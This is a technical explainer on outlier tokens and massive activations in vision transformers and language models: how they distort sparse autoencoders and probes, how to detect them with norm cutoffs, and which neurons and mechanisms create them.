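# How outlier tokens in vision transformers distort feature dictionaries

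## Tokens, sparse autoencoders and probes

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. In many of the larger ViTs, a few tokens grow far longer than the rest partway through the network. These outlier tokens mostly sit on plain parts of the image, such as sky or a blank wall, and carry little information about their original patch. They complicate statistical analysis of the network's internal vectors, because a handful of very long vectors can dominate a variance or a squared error. Two tools for this analysis are the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few learned directions, and the probe, a simple model that predicts one property from the vector. Language models, which are transformers that work on pieces of text, have similar outliers at the first token and a few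 others, and some of the better evidence comes from these models.

### One image through a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, until then mostly a language architecture, to images with as few changes as possible. For example, a model with patches of 14 × 14 pixels divides a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into 16 × 16 = 256 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch's 588 colour values (14 × 14 pixels in three colours) into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the "Base" size of model. The model then adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid, and the result is a patch token. Alongside the patch tokens, the model processes a CLS token (for "class"), a vector that starts out the same for every image and ends up as the model's summary of the whole image.

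These 257 vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the Base size. A layer has two blocks, attention and MLP. Neither block replaces a token. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z'' = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

This running sum is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the token's activations. An update stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it, so one very large update can persist for many layers. LN stands for layer normalisation, which brings each token to a standard scale before a block processes it.

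Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the block computes positive weights that sum to one over all the tokens in the image, then uses them to take a weighted sum of transformed copies of those tokens. It does this several times in parallel, with different learned parameters each time. Plotting the CLS token's weights over the grid of patches gives an attention map. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in the Base size. Each neuron computes one number from the token and adds its own fixed direction, scaled by that number, to the residual stream.

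The norm of a token is the length of its vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The network's blocks take a normalised copy of each token as input, but an SAE or a probe on the residual stream receives the token at its full norm unless whoever trains it rescales the tokens first.

### Bright squares on an empty sky

A norm map colours each of the 256 patches by the norm of its token near the end of the network. For the dog photograph, the map from a large ViT might be dark nearly everywhere, with a few isolated bright squares in the empty sky. Those squares mark outlier tokens, which are tokens whose norm is far above that of most tokens in the same layer. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied them mainly in DINOv2, a family of ViTs that Meta trained on unlabelled images. The outliers there had roughly ten times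 the usual norm and made up about 2% of tokens, which would be five or six of our 256, although the right cutoff differs between models. An artifact is a visible spike in a norm map or an attention map, and it may or may not be at the position of an outlier token.

Darcet and colleagues also proposed a remedy, the register token. They added this extra token, which has no image content, to the input during training so that the network need not use patches for internal computation. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) achieved a similar effect in already trained models without retraining. They added a token, called a test-time register, and redirected the activations of a few MLP neurons into it.

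A massive activation is a single extreme number, whereas an outlier token is a whole vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines a massive activation as a value above 100 in magnitude and at least around 1,000 times the median. Sun and colleagues found at most four among some 40,000 activations in the language model LLaMA2-7B, and also found them in large ViTs of the DINOv2 and CLIP families (CLIP models learn to match images with captions). A massive activation normally makes its token an outlier, because one coordinate of 2,000 gives the token a norm of at least 2,000. But a token can also have a large norm because many of its coordinates are moderately large. In MAE, a ViT that learns by filling in hidden patches, Sun and colleagues saw one coordinate that was large in every token, so it did not make any token stand out.

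An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. In language models it is typically the first token, even when that token has no particular meaning (*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, 2024). In ViTs, Jiang and colleagues observed that outlier patches attract strong attention from the CLS token. Sinks and massive activations often occur together, but they can be separated, at least in language models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) suppressed each without the other and saw no loss in language-modelling performance.

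### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Reading a network neuron by neuron works badly, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and a network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang et al., 2025), a study of DINOv2, starts from the hypothesis that each concept has its own direction in activation space, that these directions are nearly perpendicular, and that any one token is a sum of only a few of them. This would explain both problems. A token on a dog's ear, for example, might be mostly a sum of the directions for "fur" and "edge against the sky". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to find those directions without labels. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and a feature is one of the directions together with its activation. With a good dictionary, a researcher can look at the images that activate a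 feature most, or check which features a classifier relies on.

Write $x$ for a token's activations ($d$ numbers) and $m$ for the number of features, with $m$ larger than $d$. The SAE has an encoder, which computes the feature activations $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the token from them:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

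Here $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are the dictionary directions, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the activations to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, the squared distance between the token and its reconstruction. With more features than coordinates, an SAE that could use all of them at once could copy its input perfectly without revealing anything about it. How useful the features are therefore depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity.

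The older rule combines ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, with an L1 penalty on the size of the activations:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,(|z_1| + \dots + |z_m|)$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active, but the trainer has to find the right value by trial. The directions must also stay at unit length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, argue that the penalty also shrinks activations that ought to be large. They prefer TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations of each token, sets the others to zero, and needs no penalty. However, TopK allots the same number of features to every token, so a patch of blank sky gets as many as the dog's eye.

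Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed TopK's fixed limit of $k$ features per token. BatchTopK pools the activations from a batch of $n$ tokens and keeps the $n \times k$ largest. Suppose $k = 2$, and two tokens have the candidate activations 9, 7, 6, 1 and 3, 2, 1, 0. TopK keeps 9 and 7 for the first token and 3 and 2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 9, 7, 6 and 3, so the first token gets three features and the second gets one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the pooled ranking, so a token's features no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch. In a language model, Bussmann and colleagues saw some tokens use a single feature and others more than 80. Because BatchTopK compares raw activations across tokens, a token's overall scale can affect how many features it gets, which doesn't happen under TopK.

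$L_0$ is the average number of active features per token. TopK and BatchTopK fix it in advance through $k$, whereas with an L1 penalty it is determined during training.

Some features never activate on any input. These dead features receive no gradient, so training cannot improve them. If 70% of its features are dead, a dictionary of 32,000 has at most 9,600 in use. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes two ways a feature can be dead. Its value before ReLU may be negative on every input, or it may be positive but never among the $k$ largest. In the paper's comparison, vision and biology models tended to have more dead features than language models. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in language-model SAEs. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE,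 partly with an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

Researchers still disagree about whether the directions an SAE finds are the units a network computes with. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites the accumulating failures of SAEs on practical tasks as a reason for doubt.

### Variance, PC1, FVU and a probe in two dimensions

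Suppose tokens had two coordinates instead of 768. Four ordinary patches that show the dog have tokens at (0, 1), and four that show the lawn have tokens at (0, −1). A ninth token, from a patch of sky, is an outlier at (9, 0).

| Tokens | Position | Norm | Squared distance from the mean, horizontal | Squared distance from the mean, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on the dog | (0, +1) | 1 | 1 each | 1 each |
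| 4 on the lawn | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 each | 1 each |
| 1 in the sky | (9, 0) | 9 | 64 | 0 |
| Total | mean (1, 0) | | 72 | 8 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Here the total variance is 80/9, and the horizontal direction accounts for 72/80 of it, or 90%. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which the tokens vary most. In this example it is the horizontal axis, but without the one outlier among the nine tokens it would be the vertical axis, which separates dog from lawn. PC1's share of the variance can be even larger in real models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that PC1 accounts for 96.2% of the variance of patch tokens in DINOv2-base.

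The usual score for an SAE's reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean token. An FVU of 0 means a perfect copy, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than answering with the mean every time. Many papers give the same figure the other way round, as variance explained, which is 1 minus the FVU.

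If an SAE reconstructs the horizontal coordinate of the nine tokens exactly and outputs zero for the vertical one, its squared errors add up to 8 out of 80, so its FVU is 0.10 and it explains 90% of the variance. But its reconstructions of the dog patches and the lawn patches are identical. Its content FVU, which is the same ratio after projecting PC1 out of both the activations and the errors, would be 1. A low FVU is also only partial evidence that a dictionary is good. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every token perfectly, using one feature per token, and have no interesting structure.

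A linear probe is a weighted sum of a token's coordinates plus a constant, $w \cdot x + c$. A researcher fits the weights to labelled examples while the network stays fixed. Suppose $w = (0, 1)$, $c = 0$, and a positive result means "dog". The probe then classifies all eight ordinary patches correctly, but it returns exactly zero for the outlier and so doesn't classify it. It also returns zero for the SAE's copy of every token.

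High accuracy from a probe means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property, but it does not show that the network uses it. Probes also work on SAE features instead of raw activations. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The classifiers reached 83.2% accuracy from DINOv2's CLS token and 83.8% from the SAE features of that token.

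Olson and colleagues used only the CLS token, but SAE training often uses every token in the image. Fel and colleagues fitted one dictionary of 32,000 features, with eight active per token, to all 261 tokens of a DINOv2 model (256 patches, the CLS token and four registers). *CLIP-Scope?*, a LessWrong post that accompanied a public release of SAEs for a ViT, describes dictionaries of 65,536 features, each fitted to all 257 tokens at its layer. This approach pools different kinds of token, such as a patch on a dog's ear, a summary of the whole image and an outlier on blank sky, into one population with a single mean, variance and error score. The few tokens with very large norms can then have an outsized effect on what the dictionary or probe learns and on how good its score looks.

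## Finding the outlier tokens in a model

A vision transformer can have outlier tokens in its later layers but none at its output, so a check for them has to be done at the layer whose activations the SAE or probe will use. The check involves measuring the norm of every patch token at that layer, seeing whether some tokens form a separate high-norm group, choosing a cutoff between that group and the rest, and looking at where the flagged tokens are in the images.

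### From a histogram to a cutoff

A few thousand images are enough to find the outlier tokens. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set to repeat the experiments of Darcet and colleagues on a wider range of models. The token norms should come from the residual stream before any layer normalisation, which would hide the difference between outliers and other tokens. The outlier count should include only patch tokens, because the CLS token and registers can also have large norms.

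The next step is to plot a histogram of the norms, which will have two peaks if the outliers form a separate group. In DINOv2-g, the largest DINOv2 model, Darcet and colleagues found that most patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100, with a small second peak much further out. They set the cutoff by hand at 150, and 2.37% of tokens were above it. A peak that small is easy to miss on a linear axis, so it helps to plot the counts on a logarithmic scale.

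Other models give less tidy pictures. Baxevanakis and colleagues describe three shapes at the output:

- OpenCLIP-B, an open reproduction of CLIP in the Base size, has two humps, and the tokens in the second one appear as bright spots in the norm map.
- DeiT3-S, a small model that learned from labelled images, has a single hump with most norms between 200 and 900 and a tail that reaches 1,400. Its norm map looks noisy, and any cutoff along the tail is somewhat arbitrary.
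- DINOv2-base has one narrow, symmetrical hump and a clean norm map.

A cutoff chosen for one model therefore can't be relied on for another. DINOv2-g's cutoff of 150 would flag nearly every token in DeiT3-S as an outlier. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026), a study of SAE features in CLIP, sets separate cutoffs for three CLIP models and nine others, including some from SigLIP2, another family trained on captioned images. The table compares its choices with those of other papers.

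| Model | Layer | Cutoff | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | output | norm 150 | Darcet and colleagues, Ro and colleagues |
| DINOv2-base and DINOv2-L | second to last | norm 100 | Ro and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP B/16 | output | norm 75 | Jiang and colleagues |
| CLIP B/16 | output | norm 60 | Ro and colleagues |
| CLIP L/14 | output | norm 100 | Ro and colleagues |
| DeiT3, three sizes | 10th, 9th and 18th | norm 500, 500 and 1,000 | Ro and colleagues |
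| SigLIP2, three sizes | output | norm 150, 150 and 300 | Ro and colleagues |
| Any model | output | top 2% of norms | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| DINOv2-base | 9th of 12 | ten times the median | Delisle and Tan |

The top-2% rule is convenient for comparing many models, but it can't show whether a model has outliers, because it flags 2% of tokens in every model, or 25,600 tokens for 5,000 images of 256 patches each. Baxevanakis and colleagues included DINOv2-S as a contrasting case because its norm map has no artifacts, and the rule still flagged tokens in it. In DINOv2-g, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, the flagged patches resembled their neighbours more than other patches did. In DINOv2-S they resembled their neighbours less, which suggests that the rule had only picked out the ordinary tokens with the largest norms.

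The rule also miscounts outliers in models that have them. In DINOv2-g, it would miss about one in six of the tokens with norms above 150. In a model where only 1% of tokens are outliers, half of the tokens it flags would be ordinary.

A cutoff set at a multiple of the median avoids this, since it flags nothing when no token stands out. But the outliers at DINOv2-g's output have only about ten times the usual norm, so a cutoff at ten times the median could split the group. Delisle and Tan tried several multiples on a language model, Qwen3-8B-Base. At an early and a middle layer, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median all removed the same 0.8% of tokens. At layer 30, the cutoffs of 5 and 10 times still removed 0.8%, but the cutoff of 20 times removed none. The same test works for a vision transformer, where a cutoff lies in a real gap if halving or doubling it barely changes the number of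 flagged tokens.

The last step is to draw the flagged tokens on the images. If they cover an object instead of plain background, their high norms probably reflect what the patches show. Baxevanakis and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image. Its high-norm tokens clustered on meaningful regions.

A further check is to compare which coordinates are largest in each flagged token. Tokens that share their largest coordinates are more likely to be one group with a single cause. In the CLIP and DINOv2 models that Sun and colleagues examined, massive activations appeared on different patches from image to image but always in the same few coordinates.

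### Which models and layers have them

Darcet and colleagues found that the norms of some patches in DINOv2-g began to separate from the rest around layer 15 of 40. These outliers appeared only after about a third of training. Of the six DINOv2 sizes they compared, from Tiny to giant, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had outliers at the output.

The patches that later became outliers were very similar to their four neighbours directly after the patch embedding, before the first layer had mixed in information from elsewhere. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed this for DINOv2-g, where they found that outlier patches were about 2.5 times as likely as normal ones to lie in such low-information areas.

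The result about size holds for fewer models. Darcet and colleagues had already found outliers in the Base size of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III (DeiT3), as well as in Large, and could not fully determine which aspects of training were responsible. In their replication, Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in DeiT3-S, DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, with at least as many in OpenCLIP-B as in the much larger OpenCLIP-H. DeiT3-S is the weakest of these cases because its histogram has a tail but no second hump.

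They also found two humps in every size of PVT except the smallest. PVT is a transformer that reduces the resolution of its patch grid in stages, and one of the affected versions has only 25 million parameters. However, PVT's high-norm patches were no more similar to their neighbours than other patches were, so the link with plain background may not extend beyond standard ViTs.

How strongly outliers show up depends on the layer as well as the model. In DINOv2-L, Jiang and colleagues saw outliers appear at layer 17 of 24, but the maximum norm dropped so far at the output of the last layer that they identified the outliers from the second-to-last layer instead. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, found a similar pattern in SigLIP2-B, where outliers were strongest in the second-to-last layer and weaker in the final output. In diffusion transformers,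 which generate images by removing noise step by step, they found that outliers were concentrated in the intermediate layers.

| Model | Where outliers appear |
|---|---|
| DINO B/16 (the predecessor of DINOv2) | none at the output |
| DINOv2-S | none at the output |
| DINOv2-base | none at the output, but present after the 9th and 11th of 12 layers |
| DINOv2-L | from layer 17 of 24, with a lower maximum norm at the output |
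| DINOv2-g | from about layer 15 of 40 up to the output |
| OpenCLIP B/16 | from layer 6 of 12 |
| CLIP L/14 | massive activations from layer 13 of 24 |
| SigLIP2-B | in the last few layers, strongest in the second to last |
| MAE L | no massive activations in the second-to-last layer |

Papers number layers differently. Jiang and colleagues, like Delisle and Tan, start from 0, so their "layer 8" is the ninth layer. Ro and colleagues start from 1.

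The replication also found that high attention and high norm, which Darcet and colleagues had treated as the same thing, don't always occur together. In DINOv2-g, the attention and norm maps look nearly identical. In DINOv2-L, however, Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches that dominated the attention map even though their output norms looked normal. They call these high-attention tokens to distinguish them from high-norm tokens.

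The two maps may disagree partly because they describe different points in the network. The last layer's attention map depends on the tokens as they enter that layer, whereas the norm map shows them as they leave it. Given the drop that Jiang and colleagues measured in the last layer of DINOv2-L, a patch could be an outlier when it enters the layer and look ordinary when it leaves. A norm map from the second-to-last layer would show how many of the artifacts this explains, but whatever the result, an attention map is a poor substitute for measuring norms.

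### The case of DINOv2-base

DINOv2-base is popular for experiments because it is small, but the published results on it seem to contradict each other. Darcet and colleagues saw no outliers in the Base size, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found a single narrow peak in the distribution of token norms. Yet Delisle and Tan measured a maximum norm 57 times the median. In the version with registers, the ratio was only 1.71.

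The maximum describes only one token, but the variance makes it implausible that this token was the only outlier. Delisle and Tan used 512 images with 256 patches each, or 131,072 tokens. If the variance of the ordinary tokens is about the square of the median norm, one token at 57 times the median adds 57² / 131,072, or about 2.5%, to the total. For PC1 to account for 96.2% of the variance, as it did in their data, the sample would need roughly a thousand such tokens, or about two per image.

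One likely reason for the disagreement is that Delisle and Tan took their activations after the ninth of twelve layers, while the other two teams looked at the output. If the last layers of DINOv2-base shrink the outliers, as the last layer of DINOv2-L does, all three measurements can be right.

Delisle and Tan used images from CIFAR-100, which are only 32 pixels wide. Filling a grid of 16 × 16 patches, each 14 pixels wide, means enlarging the images sevenfold, so each patch covers just 2 × 2 of the original pixels. Most patches are therefore smooth and resemble their neighbours, and outliers tend to form in such patches.

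Ro and colleagues provide some evidence that the layer matters more. Using ordinary ImageNet photographs, they found tokens with norms above their cutoff of 100 after the eleventh layer of DINOv2-base. Enlarged images are therefore not necessary for outliers in this model, although they may produce more of them or give them larger norms. Nobody has separated the two explanations, though a simple experiment could do so by running both sets of images through the model and recording the norms after every layer. For now, the finding that DINOv2-base has no outliers applies only to its output, and anyone who trains an SAE on an earlier layer will probably encounter outliers.

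### Outliers move when the crop moves

A large sky contains dozens of equally plain patches, but only a few of them become outliers. Ro and colleagues designed a test of whether a patch's own content determines which ones do. For a model with a 16 × 16 grid of 14-pixel patches, the test resizes the photograph to 238 × 238 pixels, one patch wider and taller than the model's input. It then cuts out two 224 × 224 crops, one from the top-left corner and one from the bottom-right. The crops share a block of 15 × 15 patches with identical pixels. But each shared patch is shifted by one row and one column between the crops, so the model adds a different position vector to it, and the crops have different patches along their edges.

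If content alone determined the outliers, the same patches would be outliers in both crops. To measure how far the outliers move, Ro and colleagues take the CLS token's attention over the shared patches and split it into attention on outliers and attention on other tokens. They rescale each part to sum to one and compare it between the two crops using earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount of attention moved times the distance it travels, in patches. If all the attention were on one outlier and that outlier moved four patches to the left, the distance would be 4.

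The averages over 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, were:

| Model | Outlier tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/16 | 5.39 | 2.50 |
| CLIP L/14 | 4.41 | 1.33 |
| CLIP L/14, 336-pixel input | 5.18 | 1.49 |
| DINOv2-base | 6.96 | 0.61 |
| DeiT3-base | 5.97 | 0.38 |
| SigLIP2-base | 7.18 | 3.75 |

The gap appeared at every shift size that Ro and colleagues tried, from one to six patches, on CLIP with 336-pixel input. The distance for outliers stayed between 5.2 and 6.9, while the distance for other tokens rose slowly from 1.5 to 2.0.

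Some of the distance may come from the cutoff. A token just above the cutoff in one crop can fall just below it in the other, and because an image has only a few outliers, one such change shifts a large share of the attention. The results also vary widely, with a spread of ±3.35 around the 4.41 for CLIP L/14. Still, the difference is large in models with quite different training, which supports Ro and colleagues' conclusion that being an outlier is not a fixed property of a patch. The difference is also compatible with the finding about plain patches, since content may determine which patches can become outliers, and position and surroundings may determine which of them do. The test changes position and surroundings together, so it can't show which matters more.

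A list of outlier positions is valid only for one exact crop, so a pipeline that filters tokens from random crops has to measure the token norms again on every pass.

### Where to look in a language model

Outliers in language models are easier to find, because their positions are more predictable. Sun and colleagues sorted the models they examined into three groups by where the massive activations occur:

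- **The first token only:** LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2.
- **The first token and the first full stop or line break:** LLaMA2-7B and its chat version.
- **The first token, punctuation and some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of":** LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2.

They also start earlier than in vision transformers. In LLaMA2-7B they appear at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30, so most layers that a researcher might choose for an SAE will contain them.

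Special tokens, such as the start token that many tokenisers add to a text, are worth checking separately. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first position removed the dominant direction in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Qwen-2.5-7B or the Pythia models. In Gemma-2-2B, with texts of up to 128 tokens, most of it remained until they also left out the special tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position no longer worked when they stopped the tokeniser from adding the start token. Checking norms by position and token type, with the same tokeniser settings as the SAE's training data, will catch such cases.

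## What creates outlier tokens and what the model uses them for

In the vision transformers that researchers have traced in detail, a few MLP neurons create the outlier tokens, and later layers give those tokens a large share of their attention. Switching off the neurons removes the outliers but also makes the model less accurate. Researchers agree less about what the model uses the outliers for, and much of the evidence on that question comes from language models.

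### A few neurons in one layer

Jiang and colleagues recorded the largest patch norm after every attention and MLP block of OpenCLIP B/16, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. The norm jumped at the MLP block of layer 6 (counting from 0), and the CLS token's strongest attention to any single patch rose right after. They compared the activity of that block's neurons on each image's largest-norm patch and on a random ordinary patch. On the outlier patches, most neurons had activations close to zero, and fewer than ten were consistently very active. The neurons they mapped in detail were active at all of an image's outliers and almost nowhere else. In DINOv2-L, they found fewer than 25 such neurons in layer 17, where its outliers first appear.

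They call these register neurons. To find them in another model, choose a norm cutoff and record the set $O_i$ of outlier positions in each of $M$ images. Then score every neuron $n$ in every layer $\ell$ up to a chosen one by its average activation $a$ at those positions:

$$\text{score}(\ell, n) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p \in O_i} a_{\ell,n}(i, p)$$

The neurons with the highest scores are the candidates. For OpenCLIP B/16, Jiang and colleagues searched layers 0 to 5 with a cutoff of 75 and kept ten neurons. For DINOv2-L, they searched up to layer 17 with a cutoff of 150 and kept 45. The OpenCLIP search can stop before the jump because some earlier neurons are already active at the positions that later become outliers, and changing them also changes the neurons in layer 6. The score ignores ordinary patches, so a neuron that is very active everywhere would also rank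 high. Computing the same average over ordinary patches would identify such neurons.

A high score is only a correlation, so Jiang and colleagues tested whether the neurons determine where outliers form. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation anywhere in the image to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch took on the high norm and the CLS token's attention, and the original outliers disappeared. They could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, even when they used the register neurons' high activations. The effect therefore depends on the direction a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as the size of its activation. In the register neurons they inspected, that direction had large weights in the same few coordinates, which fits the finding that massive activations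 always occur in fixed coordinates.

Turning a patch into an outlier also hides what the patch shows. CLIP tends to misclassify an object that has the name of a different object written on it. On a dataset of about 1,000 such images, it predicted the written name 50.5% of the time. Moving the outliers onto the text reduced this to 7.5%, nearly the same as painting over the text in the image (7.6%).

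It is still unclear why register neurons respond to some plain patches and not others. Jiang and colleagues studied only neurons and note that attention layers or position vectors may contribute.

### What deletion costs

Setting register neurons to zero at every position stops outliers from forming. Jiang and colleagues report that this also reduces performance by about 20% in relative terms. OpenCLIP B/16's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where the model matches images to category names without training on labelled examples, fell from 71.3% to 55.6%, a relative drop of 22%.

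They recovered all of it by giving the attention blocks a constant in place of the outliers. Each of the parallel computations in an attention block, called a head, derives a query, a key and a value from every token. The weight that one token gives another grows with the inner product of the first token's query and the second token's key, and the values are what the head sums with these weights. Jiang and colleagues added one extra key $k'$ and one extra value $v'$ to every head:

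$$\text{Attention} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top \;\; k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d$ is the dimension of each key. To get $k'$ and $v'$, they moved the outlier activity into an added token and averaged that token's keys and values over 1,000 images. Although $k'$ and $v'$ were the same for every image, accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no high norms appeared in any layer.

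Sun and colleagues, in their 2024 work on massive activations, had already seen the same contrast between deleting the signal and holding it constant:

| Model | What the experimenters changed | Unchanged | Zero | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP B/16 | register neurons | 71.3% | 55.6% | 71.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | massive activations at layer 2 | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | massive activations at layer 4 | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

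The language-model figures are average accuracies on five question-answering tasks. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing at most four massive activations ruined the model, while zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect. In a Large CLIP model, zeroing the two largest massive activations caused a significant drop in accuracy, while setting them to their means caused almost no drop.

### How a few huge coordinates attract attention

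The most detailed account of how large activations lead to attention sinks comes from language models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the fourth of Llama 2 7B's 64 blocks (counting attention and MLP blocks separately) adds the extreme values. Later blocks contribute 100 to 1,000 times less in those coordinates, so the values stay in the residual stream until the 62nd block adds similar values with the opposite sign.

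The fourth block is an MLP block, and for the affected coordinates its output is approximately

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde{h})^2$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the normalised token, $s$ is a direction that all the affected coordinates share, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number for each of them. A token with almost no component along $s$ passes through unremarkably. A token that lines up with $s$ receives huge values in all the affected coordinates at once, always in the same proportions.

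The first token lines up with $s$ because tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens. The first token therefore attends only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position in seven models, and over 98% of the items developed massive activations. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, with a similar result.

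Normalisation then makes these tokens nearly identical. Suppose two tokens share the values 2,500 and −1,500 in two coordinates, and their other 4,094 coordinates are unrelated and typically around 0.5 in magnitude. The two shared coordinates give a length of about 2,900 and the others together about 32, so the cosine similarity between the tokens is about 0.9999. Their keys are nearly identical too. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, and those heads develop an attention sink.

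*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces massive activations to one early layer, using Qwen3-4B as its main example. It gives a larger role to the normalisation just before the MLP. The normalisation's learned scales enlarge the first token much more than the others, and the MLP then multiplies the difference. After that layer, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. The two accounts differ slightly on how sudden the change is, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues found two such blocks in Qwen2.5-7B.

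GPT-2 produces the same result through a different mechanism. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) start with the model's query bias, a learned constant that each head adds to every query. Its inner product with a token's key raises or lowers the attention to that token by the same amount for every query. The first MLP turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with a few massive coordinates, and the query bias responds most strongly to those coordinates. The table shows the average attention to the first token under some of their interventions.

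| Intervention | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Zero the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP-processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Zero the first token's word vector | 0.561 |
| Zero the key weights for the three massive coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero three random sets of key weights | 0.563 |

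Other language models have attention sinks despite lacking a query bias or learned position vectors, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks through different components. We should therefore be cautious about applying an explanation from one language model to vision transformers. Vision transformers share the later steps, which involve a few neurons, fixed coordinates and attention that follows the norm. But their outliers change position from image to image, so a position vector alone can't be the trigger.

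*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) offers one explanation for why training produces such extreme values in language models. When many tokens attend to a sink, their gradients all flow back to it. A massive activation at the sink reduces these gradients because normalisation passes smaller gradients to longer vectors. Changing the value vectors in attention to reduce the gradients suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place.

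### Storage or a constant

Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. They proposed this mainly because a classifier given a single outlier token identifies the image's category much better than one given an ordinary patch token, and because the outliers disappear when the model has register tokens to use instead.

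The classifier shows that the information is present, but neither observation shows that later layers retrieve it. A register could equally well hold a constant. Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations act as fixed bias terms. To test this on DINOv2 models with four registers, they replaced every register, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. This removes anything a register could store about a particular image. ImageNet accuracy went from 81.9% to 81.7% in the Small model, 84.8% to 85.0% in Base and 86.3% to 86.2% in Large, and stayed at 87.0% in the largest.

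Together with the constant key and value in OpenCLIP, this is strong evidence that classification does not depend on retrieving stored information from these tokens. It is weaker evidence about tasks such as segmentation or depth estimation, which neither experiment measured. Registers may also do more than hold a constant. When Jiang and colleagues merged the four trained registers of DINOv2-L into one token by keeping the largest value in each coordinate, the merged token's effect on the other tokens was similar but not identical to the original effect, with a cosine similarity of 0.834.

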